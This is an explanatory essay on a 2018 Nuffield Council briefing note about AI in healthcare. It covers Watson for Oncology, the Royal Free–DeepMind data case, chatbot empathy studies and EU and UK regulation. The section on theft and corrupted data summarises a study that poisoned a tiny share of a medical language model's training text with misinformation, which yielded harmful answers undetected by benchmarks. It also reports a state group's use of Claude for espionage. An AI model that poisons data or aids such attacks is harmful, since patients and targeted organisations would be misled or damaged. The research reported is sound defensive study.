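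The Council treated trust as necessary for AI to succeed, but trust is useful only if the tool is trustworthy. The Danish doctors compared Watson's advice with their own decisions and had grounds to reject it. The Mongolian doctors followed nearly all of its suggestions and had no specialist at hand to notice a bad one.

Later research has not settled how good Watson's advice was. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies of Watson and found that its agreement with doctors ranged from 23.2 to 95.83 per cent. Agreement was generally lower for older patients, for advanced cancers and in places with limited access to the recommended treatments. Programs that worked through published guidelines step by step usually agreed with doctors more closely. In one study of 1,873 prostate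 cancer patients, 99 per cent of the doctors' decisions were among the options such a program recommended or listed for consideration.

However, agreement with doctors is a weak measure, because a program that copies them perfectly also copies their mistakes, and one that improves on them must sometimes disagree. By July 2022 IBM had sold its Watson Health assets to Francisco Partners, which renamed the business Merative (Imaging Technology News, 2022). The price was reportedly more than $1 billion, according to ITPro's *IBM to sell off Watson Health assets*.

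### Public trust and the Royal Free's records

Patients may trust their doctors' tools and still object to a company holding their records. The Council gave the example of the partnership between DeepMind, Google's AI company, and the Royal Free Hospital, but said only that it had led to public debate. In September 2015 the NHS trust that runs the hospital signed an agreement with Google. The next month the trust transferred identifiable records of about 1.6 million people, and a live feed of data continued until 29 September 2017. The companies used the data to develop Streams, an app for detecting acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function).

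The Court of Appeal's judgment in *Prismall v Google* (2024) sets out what was wrong with the arrangement. The patients did not know about the transfer and nobody asked for their consent. The trust did not use the legal procedure for sharing confidential records without consent, and the contract allowed Google and DeepMind to use the data for purposes beyond patients' direct care. The case is more about who may hold medical records than about AI, because Streams used a standard NHS formula, not machine learning. DeepMind had obtained ethical approval for a machine-learning project on kidney injury but, by its own account, did not pursue it.

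In July 2017 the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), ruled that the trust had broken the law, partly because it had not adequately informed patients. In the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017), the Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, said that patients "would not have reasonably expected" this use of their information. A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* (2017) noted that the regulator asked the trust to sign an undertaking to change its practices but did not fine it. The privacy association IAPP reported that an independent review concluded that DeepMind had not broken the law, because it had only processed the data on the trust's behalf.

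In May 2018, the month of the Council's note, a law firm that carried out an audit for the trust found no breach of confidence, reasoning that testing Streams could count as part of patients' direct care. The National Data Guardian, who advises the health service on confidentiality, did not accept that. Google also said that the tests had used data from 200 to 300 patients, while the regulator referred in a letter to all 1.6 million, a dispute the Court of Appeal did not need to resolve.

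Claims Journal (2024) reported that Andrew Prismall, a Royal Free patient, sued Google and DeepMind in 2022 on behalf of everyone affected. To bring a single claim for 1.6 million people, Prismall had to show that each had a realistic prospect of winning. The courts therefore considered the weakest possible claimant, someone who had gone to hospital once about nothing sensitive, suffered no distress over the transfer and already shared the details on social media. A court would be unlikely to treat those details as private. The High Court dismissed the claim in May 2023, and the Court of Appeal dismissed Prismall's appeal on 11 December 2024. ICLR's *Prismall v Google UK Ltd*, an index of law reports, lists no later ruling.

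The judges did not find that the transfer was lawful. They said that individual patients might still sue and win if they were not too late. The usual time limit is six years, so most patients are probably too late. The judges also criticised Google for relying on a newspaper article in which Prismall, hoping to encourage organ donation, had discussed a liver transplant. The Royal Free stopped using Streams for kidney injury in about November 2019 and had stopped using the app altogether by the end of January 2023.

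The public was wary of medical AI by then. *Ethical barriers to artificial intelligence in the national health service* (Thompson and Morgan, 2020) cites a 2018 survey of 2,000 people in the UK. Only 20 per cent supported using AI in health care, and 51 per cent worried about their data privacy as AI spread. A single survey cannot show how much the Royal Free affair contributed to this wariness.

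### Illness inferred from ordinary data

The Royal Free's data were plainly medical, but the Council pointed out that AI could also detect illness from typing, smartphone movements, social media or internet searches. Parkinson's disease, for example, makes finger movements slower and less regular, which affects how long each key stays down. In *Computer keyboard interaction as an indicator of early Parkinson's disease*, Giancardo, Sánchez-Ferro and colleagues (2016) recorded the typing of people with and without the disease. Their program told the two groups apart with an AUC of 0.81, well above chance. A phone's location can reveal illness even more clearly, for example when its owner visits a dialysis clinic three times a week.

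Web searches can contain clues to an illness before it is diagnosed. In *Screening for Pancreatic Adenocarcinoma Using Signals From Web Search Logs*, Paparrizos, White and Horvitz (2016) identified people whose searches suggested that they had just learned they had pancreatic cancer, then looked back at their earlier searches for symptoms. Their model could pick out 5 to 15 per cent of these people in advance, while wrongly flagging between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 others. Because the disease is rare, most of the people flagged would still be healthy. If 100 people in a million had it, the model would find 5 and wrongly flag about 10 at the strictest setting, or find 15 and wrongly flag about 100 at the loosest. An insurer or employer acting on the result would treat the healthy people unfairly.

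The law gives health data extra protection, but people who agree to use a keyboard app or a search engine may not realise that their data can be used to infer things about their health, and they cannot object if they do not know. The Council therefore repeated its earlier advice that data projects should go beyond legal compliance and consider what people expect. The Royal Free case also supports this advice, because lawyers and the National Data Guardian could not agree on whether the testing counted as direct care, but writing to patients beforehand would have shown whether they objected.

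### Theft, corrupted data and covert surveillance

Theft of health data is common. In June 2024 a criminal group attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals, and later published patient data. NHS England counted more than 10,000 outpatient appointments postponed because of the attack. Ordinary hospital computers hold many patient records, so the attackers did not need to break into an AI system. AI can add to the risk if developers gather copies of those records in one place for training.

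The Council also expected AI to make cyber-attacks cheaper and larger. In November 2025, the American AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations.

An attacker can change what an AI system learns by corrupting its training data. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced 0.001 per cent of a model's training text with medical misinformation. The model became more likely to give harmful answers but still did as well as an untouched model on standard medical tests. This supports the Council's fear that fake data might be hard to detect. The researchers poisoned their own models, so the study shows that the attack can work but gives no evidence that anyone has used it against patients.

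Companies have screened people's health using ordinary data, sometimes openly. Facebook had software that scanned posts for signs of suicidal thoughts, and in November 2017 it announced that it was extending this to countries outside the European Union. The company publicised the programme and intended it to get people help, but it showed that a private firm could look for signs of illness among a vast number of people without asking each of them. A firm or government with worse motives could secretly do the same with people's typing or searches.

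### Independence, isolation and imitation

The Council hoped that AI would help people with chronic illnesses or disabilities to stay at home for longer, with more dignity and independence. It also worried that they would lose human contact and that AI might restrict their choices. It cited a single 2012 article, about robots caring for the elderly, for all of these effects. One device can have several of them, as when a fall sensor allows a woman to go on living alone but also persuades her son that he need not visit. Much depends on whether the technology replaces company or is used when nobody would have been there anyway.

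In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who used a chatbot over four weeks. Those who used it more tended to be lonelier and to socialise less with other people. The researchers randomly assigned the kind of chatbot and conversation but not the amount of use, so loneliness may have caused heavier use rather than resulted from it. The participants were also not patients receiving care at home.

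The Council's worry about restricted choice goes beyond its argument that patients need explanations. A monitoring system might correctly calculate that an old man is likely to fall on his daily walk, and explain the calculation perfectly. Locking the door would still wrong him, because it is up to him whether the walk is worth the risk.

Machines that imitate companions also raise the problem of deception. Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms*, ran a trial with 415 people with dementia in Australian care homes. Residents given the seal showed more pleasure than those receiving usual care, and engaged with it more than others did with an ordinary soft toy. The benefits were modest. Some people with dementia may take such a seal for a living animal, and telling them once that it is a machine will not help if they forget.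 Carers have to decide whether the pleasure justifies not correcting the mistake.

### Whether a machine can be compassionate

The Council made two different claims about compassion without distinguishing them. In the overview it referred to AI's inability to "display" some human characteristics, but in the conclusions it wrote that AI could not "possess" characteristics such as compassion. Possessing compassion means being moved by another person's suffering and wanting to relieve it. An actor can display compassion without feeling it, by speaking or acting in ways that others recognise as compassionate. Experiments with chatbots measure only whether compassion is displayed.

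The Council was wrong about AI's ability to display empathy. Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions Posted to a Public Social Media Forum*, took 195 medical questions that doctors had answered online and had ChatGPT answer them too. Health professionals who did not know which answers came from the chatbot rated 45.1 per cent of its answers as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6 per cent of the doctors'. However, the doctors were volunteers who wrote much shorter replies, and the raters were not the patients who had asked the questions.

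Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, reviewed 15 such comparisons and found that chatbots usually scored higher, with an average advantage equivalent to about two points on a ten-point scale. Nearly all the studies used written exchanges, and many used raters in place of patients. They cannot show how a chatbot compares with a nurse at the bedside, who can notice a frightened patient's silence or hold their hand.

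In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) showed participants AI-written replies and told some participants that a human had written them. Participants found the same replies more empathetic and supportive when they believed a human had written them. Patients who want someone to actually care about them want the compassion that the Council thought machines might lack, and ratings of a chatbot's words cannot show whether it has any. Hospitals must tell patients when they are talking to a machine to avoid deceiving them, but doing so may make the words less comforting.

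## How the note was received and what became of its policy questions

Most of the press coverage in May 2018 repeated the Council's press release. Medical Xpress' *The big ethical questions for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2018) is a reprint of it, and BioEdge's *Nuffield Council releases study of AI in healthcare* opens with nearly the same two paragraphs. *Nuffield Council on Bioethics releases AI brief*, on the radiology site AuntMinnieEurope, lists the nine issues and quotes the Council's director. New Atlas' *Tough questions posed for the use of AI in healthcare* is a fuller summary but adds no comment.

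Two trade publications added some analysis. Black (2018), in *AI's Ethical Concerns Go Beyond Data Security and Quality*, thought the Council had raised concerns that other notable commentaries had not addressed, especially about the psychology of patients and doctors. But where the Council had written that people might experience it as "a form of deception or fraud" when a machine poses as a human companion, Black misread the phrase as describing doctors who cannot explain a diagnosis. That is a far more serious charge against ordinary medical practice.

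Applied Clinical Trials' *New Weapons and new Warnings Over Health Research* (2018) contrasted the note with a speech in which Prime Minister Theresa May urged the NHS and companies to use AI to "transform" diagnosis. It also observed that the Council's question about regulation was how to regulate AI, not whether to. Both this article and the one in New Atlas repeated the story of the 2015 pneumonia trial that never happened.

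The mistake also appears in a Japanese translation by Hirotsugu Oba (大庭弘継), a researcher at Kyoto University. Oba translated the overview, the ethical issues, the passage on the future of AI and the conclusions in full, and summarised the rest. He added footnotes for Japanese readers, including links to an official handbook on the GDPR for Japanese companies. One footnote cites and links to the paper by Caruana and colleagues, but the translation still describes a clinical trial in 2015. The translation also states that professionals who use AI for diagnosis cannot explain the result, whereas the Council discussed what would follow if a professional could not explain it.

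### The "naive" criticism

The Council described the "key challenge" as making AI transparent and compatible with the public interest while also driving innovation. In February 2019, a health economics blogger called this "naive" in Econsalut's *Regulation of predictive analytics in medicine*, arguing that no transparent algorithm was yet available for imaging, triage or any medical app. The blogger saw the real challenge as keeping such products out of use until a regulator had checked their transparency and their accuracy, meaning sensitivity (the share of ill people a test detects) and specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly clears).

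The note did not call for a ban partly because the Council meant its briefing notes to inform discussion, not to recommend policy. The blogger seems to have partly accepted this, remarking that the Council had released "only a brief" and that readers should wait for the report.

However, the disputed sentence calls one challenge "key" and treats innovation as a goal alongside transparency. The Council thereby took a mild position on priorities without arguing for it, and someone who thinks proof of safety should come first has good reason to object. The blogger's factual claim is harder to assess. Caruana and colleagues had published a readable pneumonia model in 2015, but it was research, not a product hospitals could buy.

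### Who cited the note

Murphy, Di Ruggiero and colleagues (2021) cited the note in *Artificial intelligence for good health*, their review of the literature on the ethics of AI in health. They cited it on several points, including biased training data, systems too complex for people to understand, the isolation of patients cared for by robots, and the detection of disease outbreaks.

Murphy and colleagues also relied on the note for the story of Watson for Oncology, but stated it more strongly. The Council had written that trials were "reportedly halted in some clinics". Murphy and colleagues dropped the "reportedly" and wrote that physicians in various countries had halted the uptake of Watson. STAT, the original source, had described only the Danish hospital as halting it because of the American bias.

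Thompson and Morgan, writing about AI in the NHS in 2020, did not include the note among their ten references. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *AI and Healthcare* (2020) covered safety, privacy, data sharing, trust, accountability and health inequalities. The Council's list was similar, but so many people had written about these topics by then that the overlap is not evidence of the Council's influence.

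Official guidance did draw on the Council's work, though from an older publication. On 19 February 2019 the health secretary, Matt Hancock, announced an updated code of conduct for companies developing data-driven technology for the NHS. According to the HRA's *Updated Code of Conduct for the application of data-driven technologies* (2019), a notice from the Health Research Authority, the code had ten principles of its own. Its introduction also asked everyone involved to follow four ethical principles that the Council had developed:

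- respect for persons
- respect for human rights
- participation
- accounting for decisions

The four principles come from the Council's 2015 report on health data, *The collection, linking and use of data in biomedical research and health care*. They are easily misattributed to the 2018 note because the Council's news item *Government 'Code of Conduct for data-driven health and care technology'* (2019) ends by inviting readers to read the note as well. The note contained only questions, which the government could not copy into a code for companies as it could the 2015 report's principles.

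### Whether the note added new issues

Murphy and colleagues' review is also the best available check on the note's originality. They screened 12,722 records and kept 103, made up of 81 peer-reviewed articles and 22 reports from governments, think tanks and similar bodies. They describe this as literature up to April 2018, but they continued to collect reports until September, so their sources include the Council's note of May 2018. The comparison is therefore not limited to earlier work, though a single report can hardly have changed the overall findings.

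The review found four recurring themes in the literature: privacy and security, trust, accountability and responsibility, and bias. The table compares the Council's nine issues with the review's findings.

| The Council's issue | Where it appears in the literature reviewed |
|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | Discussions of who answers for errors |
| Responsibility | One of the four common themes |
| Validating outputs | "Black box" systems, especially in diagnosis |
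| Bias in training data | One of the four common themes |
| Protecting sensitive data | One of the four common themes |
| Public trust | One of the four common themes |
| Dignity and isolation | Papers on care robots |
| Professionals' roles and skills | Papers on diagnosis, and reports on jobs |
| Malicious use | Hacking and misuse of data, under privacy |

All nine concerns were already familiar. Black's impression that the Council had found neglected concerns may have been true of the commentaries Black had read, but it was wrong about the research. Care robots were the most common application, discussed in 48 of the 103 records, and a leading worry was that they would isolate patients. For nearly every ethical concern, the Council's own endnotes cite someone who had already raised it.

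The Council's contribution was to cover a broad range of ethical issues in about three pages. Murphy and colleagues found that academic papers usually dealt with one application or a few, while reports covered a wider range. A reader in 2018 would have needed many specialist articles to find the same material.

The Council's note also had the same gaps as the literature. Murphy and colleagues found little on the ethics of AI in public health, and the Council's entry on public health mentions outbreaks and drug reactions but doesn't discuss ethics. They found even less about poorer countries, and only 6 of the 103 records had authors based there. The Council didn't discuss poorer countries either, but that omission is easier to excuse because it wrote for a British audience.

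More seriously, few of the works reviewed included the views of the people whose welfare was in question. In one that did, people in aged care said they would prefer a robot to a human carer, even after hearing the objection that robots deceive. The Council raised the same objection but didn't report any patients' views on it.

### A law for AI or a review of existing rules

One of the Council's policy questions, which it took from the House of Lords committee, was whether governments should regulate AI as a distinct area or review the rules for each field with AI in mind. The European Union has done some of both. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, is a separate law, but it uses older product laws to identify many of the systems that face its strictest duties. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, an AI system can count as "high-risk" if it is a product, or a safety component of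 one, covered by a law on the Act's list. The EU's medical device regulations are on that list, so the maker of software that reads scans may have to satisfy both sets of rules.

Manufacturers wanted to deal with only one set of rules. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the trade body MedTech Europe argued for applying the AI requirements to medical technology solely through the device regulations. Members of the European Parliament considered a similar change for all the product laws whose goods face the Act's high-risk duties directly. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* warned that medical AI would keep the label "high-risk" but lose the safeguards that gave the label meaning. The two sides disagreed about whether general rules for medical devices can catch faults specific to AI. The asthma pattern in the pneumonia networks suggests that ordinary tests can miss such faults,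 but a second set of paperwork would not necessarily have revealed it either.

The manufacturers did not get the change they wanted this time. The compromise of May 2026 moved only machinery out of the Act's direct high-risk regime, and MedTech Europe attributed that concession to pressure from Germany. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that members approved the amendments in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The amendments also allow developers to process sensitive personal data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This could help with unequal accuracy, because developers need to know patients' ethnicity to compare a system's results across ethnic groups.

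Makers of medical devices got more time. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the high-risk duties will apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, ten years after the Council asked its question. A company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before that date can keep selling it without meeting the new duties, provided it does not significantly change the design. This spares companies from redesigning products that already work, but it also means some hospitals may be buying older systems under the older rules well into the 2030s.

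The place of medical devices in the Act is also unsettled. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed simpler device regulations, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes that the proposal would also amend the Act's list of product laws. The Parliament's health committee has approved a version that keeps most of the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that the full Parliament would vote in December. Manufacturers may therefore still get the single set of rules they wanted.

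In healthcare, Britain has followed the Council's other option and is reviewing the rules of an existing regulator. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025. The commission's call for evidence drew 761 responses, and HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reported that 73 per cent of respondents did not think the current framework was sufficient. Respondents chose to take part, and satisfied people have less reason to write in, so the figure does not measure general opinion.

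The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) summarises the recommendations, which came out on 10 September. New AI models would first receive a limited authorisation, compared to a learner driver's L-plates, and hospitals would use them under close supervision until the models were shown to work safely. Monitoring would continue after approval for as long as a device was in use. The public would be able to search for safety information about particular devices, including harmful incidents, and the MHRA would have stronger enforcement powers.

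Continuous monitoring would help with the Council's worry about systems that keep learning. The proposals also partly meet the Econsalut blogger's demand for a regulator's check before use, although the L-plate scheme would gather some of the proof the blogger wanted beforehand from supervised use on real patients. That is reasonable if the systems are properly supervised. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, which supplied research to the commission, said the test would be whether the NHS had the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the scale now needed.

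The Health Foundation also held workshops with 78 members of the public in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York. Their top priority was accuracy, and they regarded human oversight as a critical condition for using AI. This fits the view that patients need a reliable system more than an explanation of how it works, although 78 people are a small group. None of the commission's proposals is policy yet. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) says that a separate cross-government response will follow, and that the commission's work is meant to support the government's ambition to make the NHS the most AI-enabled health system in the world. The commission had to balance safety against innovation, as the Council had described.

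### Whether machines can learn ethics

The Council also left open whether anyone could code ethical values into a machine or have it learn them, and who, if anyone, should choose those values. Philosophers still disagree about whether following ethical rules amounts to being ethical. People already choose values when they design a system, so the choice is less remote than the Council made it sound. Patients had no say when doctors at one New York hospital chose which treatments Watson would prioritise, or when the developers of the American software for allocating extra care chose to predict cost instead of illness.

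### The Council's later work on AI

The full report that the Econsalut blogger was waiting for does not appear in the Council's list of its work on AI. The Council's next large project, announced with the Ada Lovelace Institute in July 2021, had a narrower subject. The two bodies studied what they called AI-powered genomic health prediction, which uses AI to estimate from people's DNA how their health may develop. The 2018 note had barely covered this, and its one genetic example, canSAR, was a tool for finding drug targets.

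Prediction from DNA makes several of the note's concerns more acute. Murphy and colleagues had found earlier writers worrying that predictions would be inaccurate for populations missing from the datasets, and that nobody could be sure who would later use the information. A wrong prediction may also be hard to recognise. A doctor can check a suspected tumour with a biopsy within days, but it may take three decades to find out whether a healthy 30-year-old will have heart disease at 60, as predicted.

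The project took a different form from the briefing note. In March 2023 the Council invited bids to run a "deliberative mini-public", in which a small group of citizens would consider the subject in depth. An early report, *DNA.I.*, described the ethical questions as "urgent" in August 2023. The final report, *Predicting: The future of health?*, was published in September 2024 and advised the NHS not to roll the technology out widely yet.

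The Council took a position with that advice, which it had declined to do in 2018. The word "yet" leaves room for wider use later if the evidence improves. The September 2024 report is the latest entry in the Council's list. The Ada Lovelace Institute has since contributed to the debate on regulation by taking part in the discussions the National Commission held before making its recommendations in 2026.
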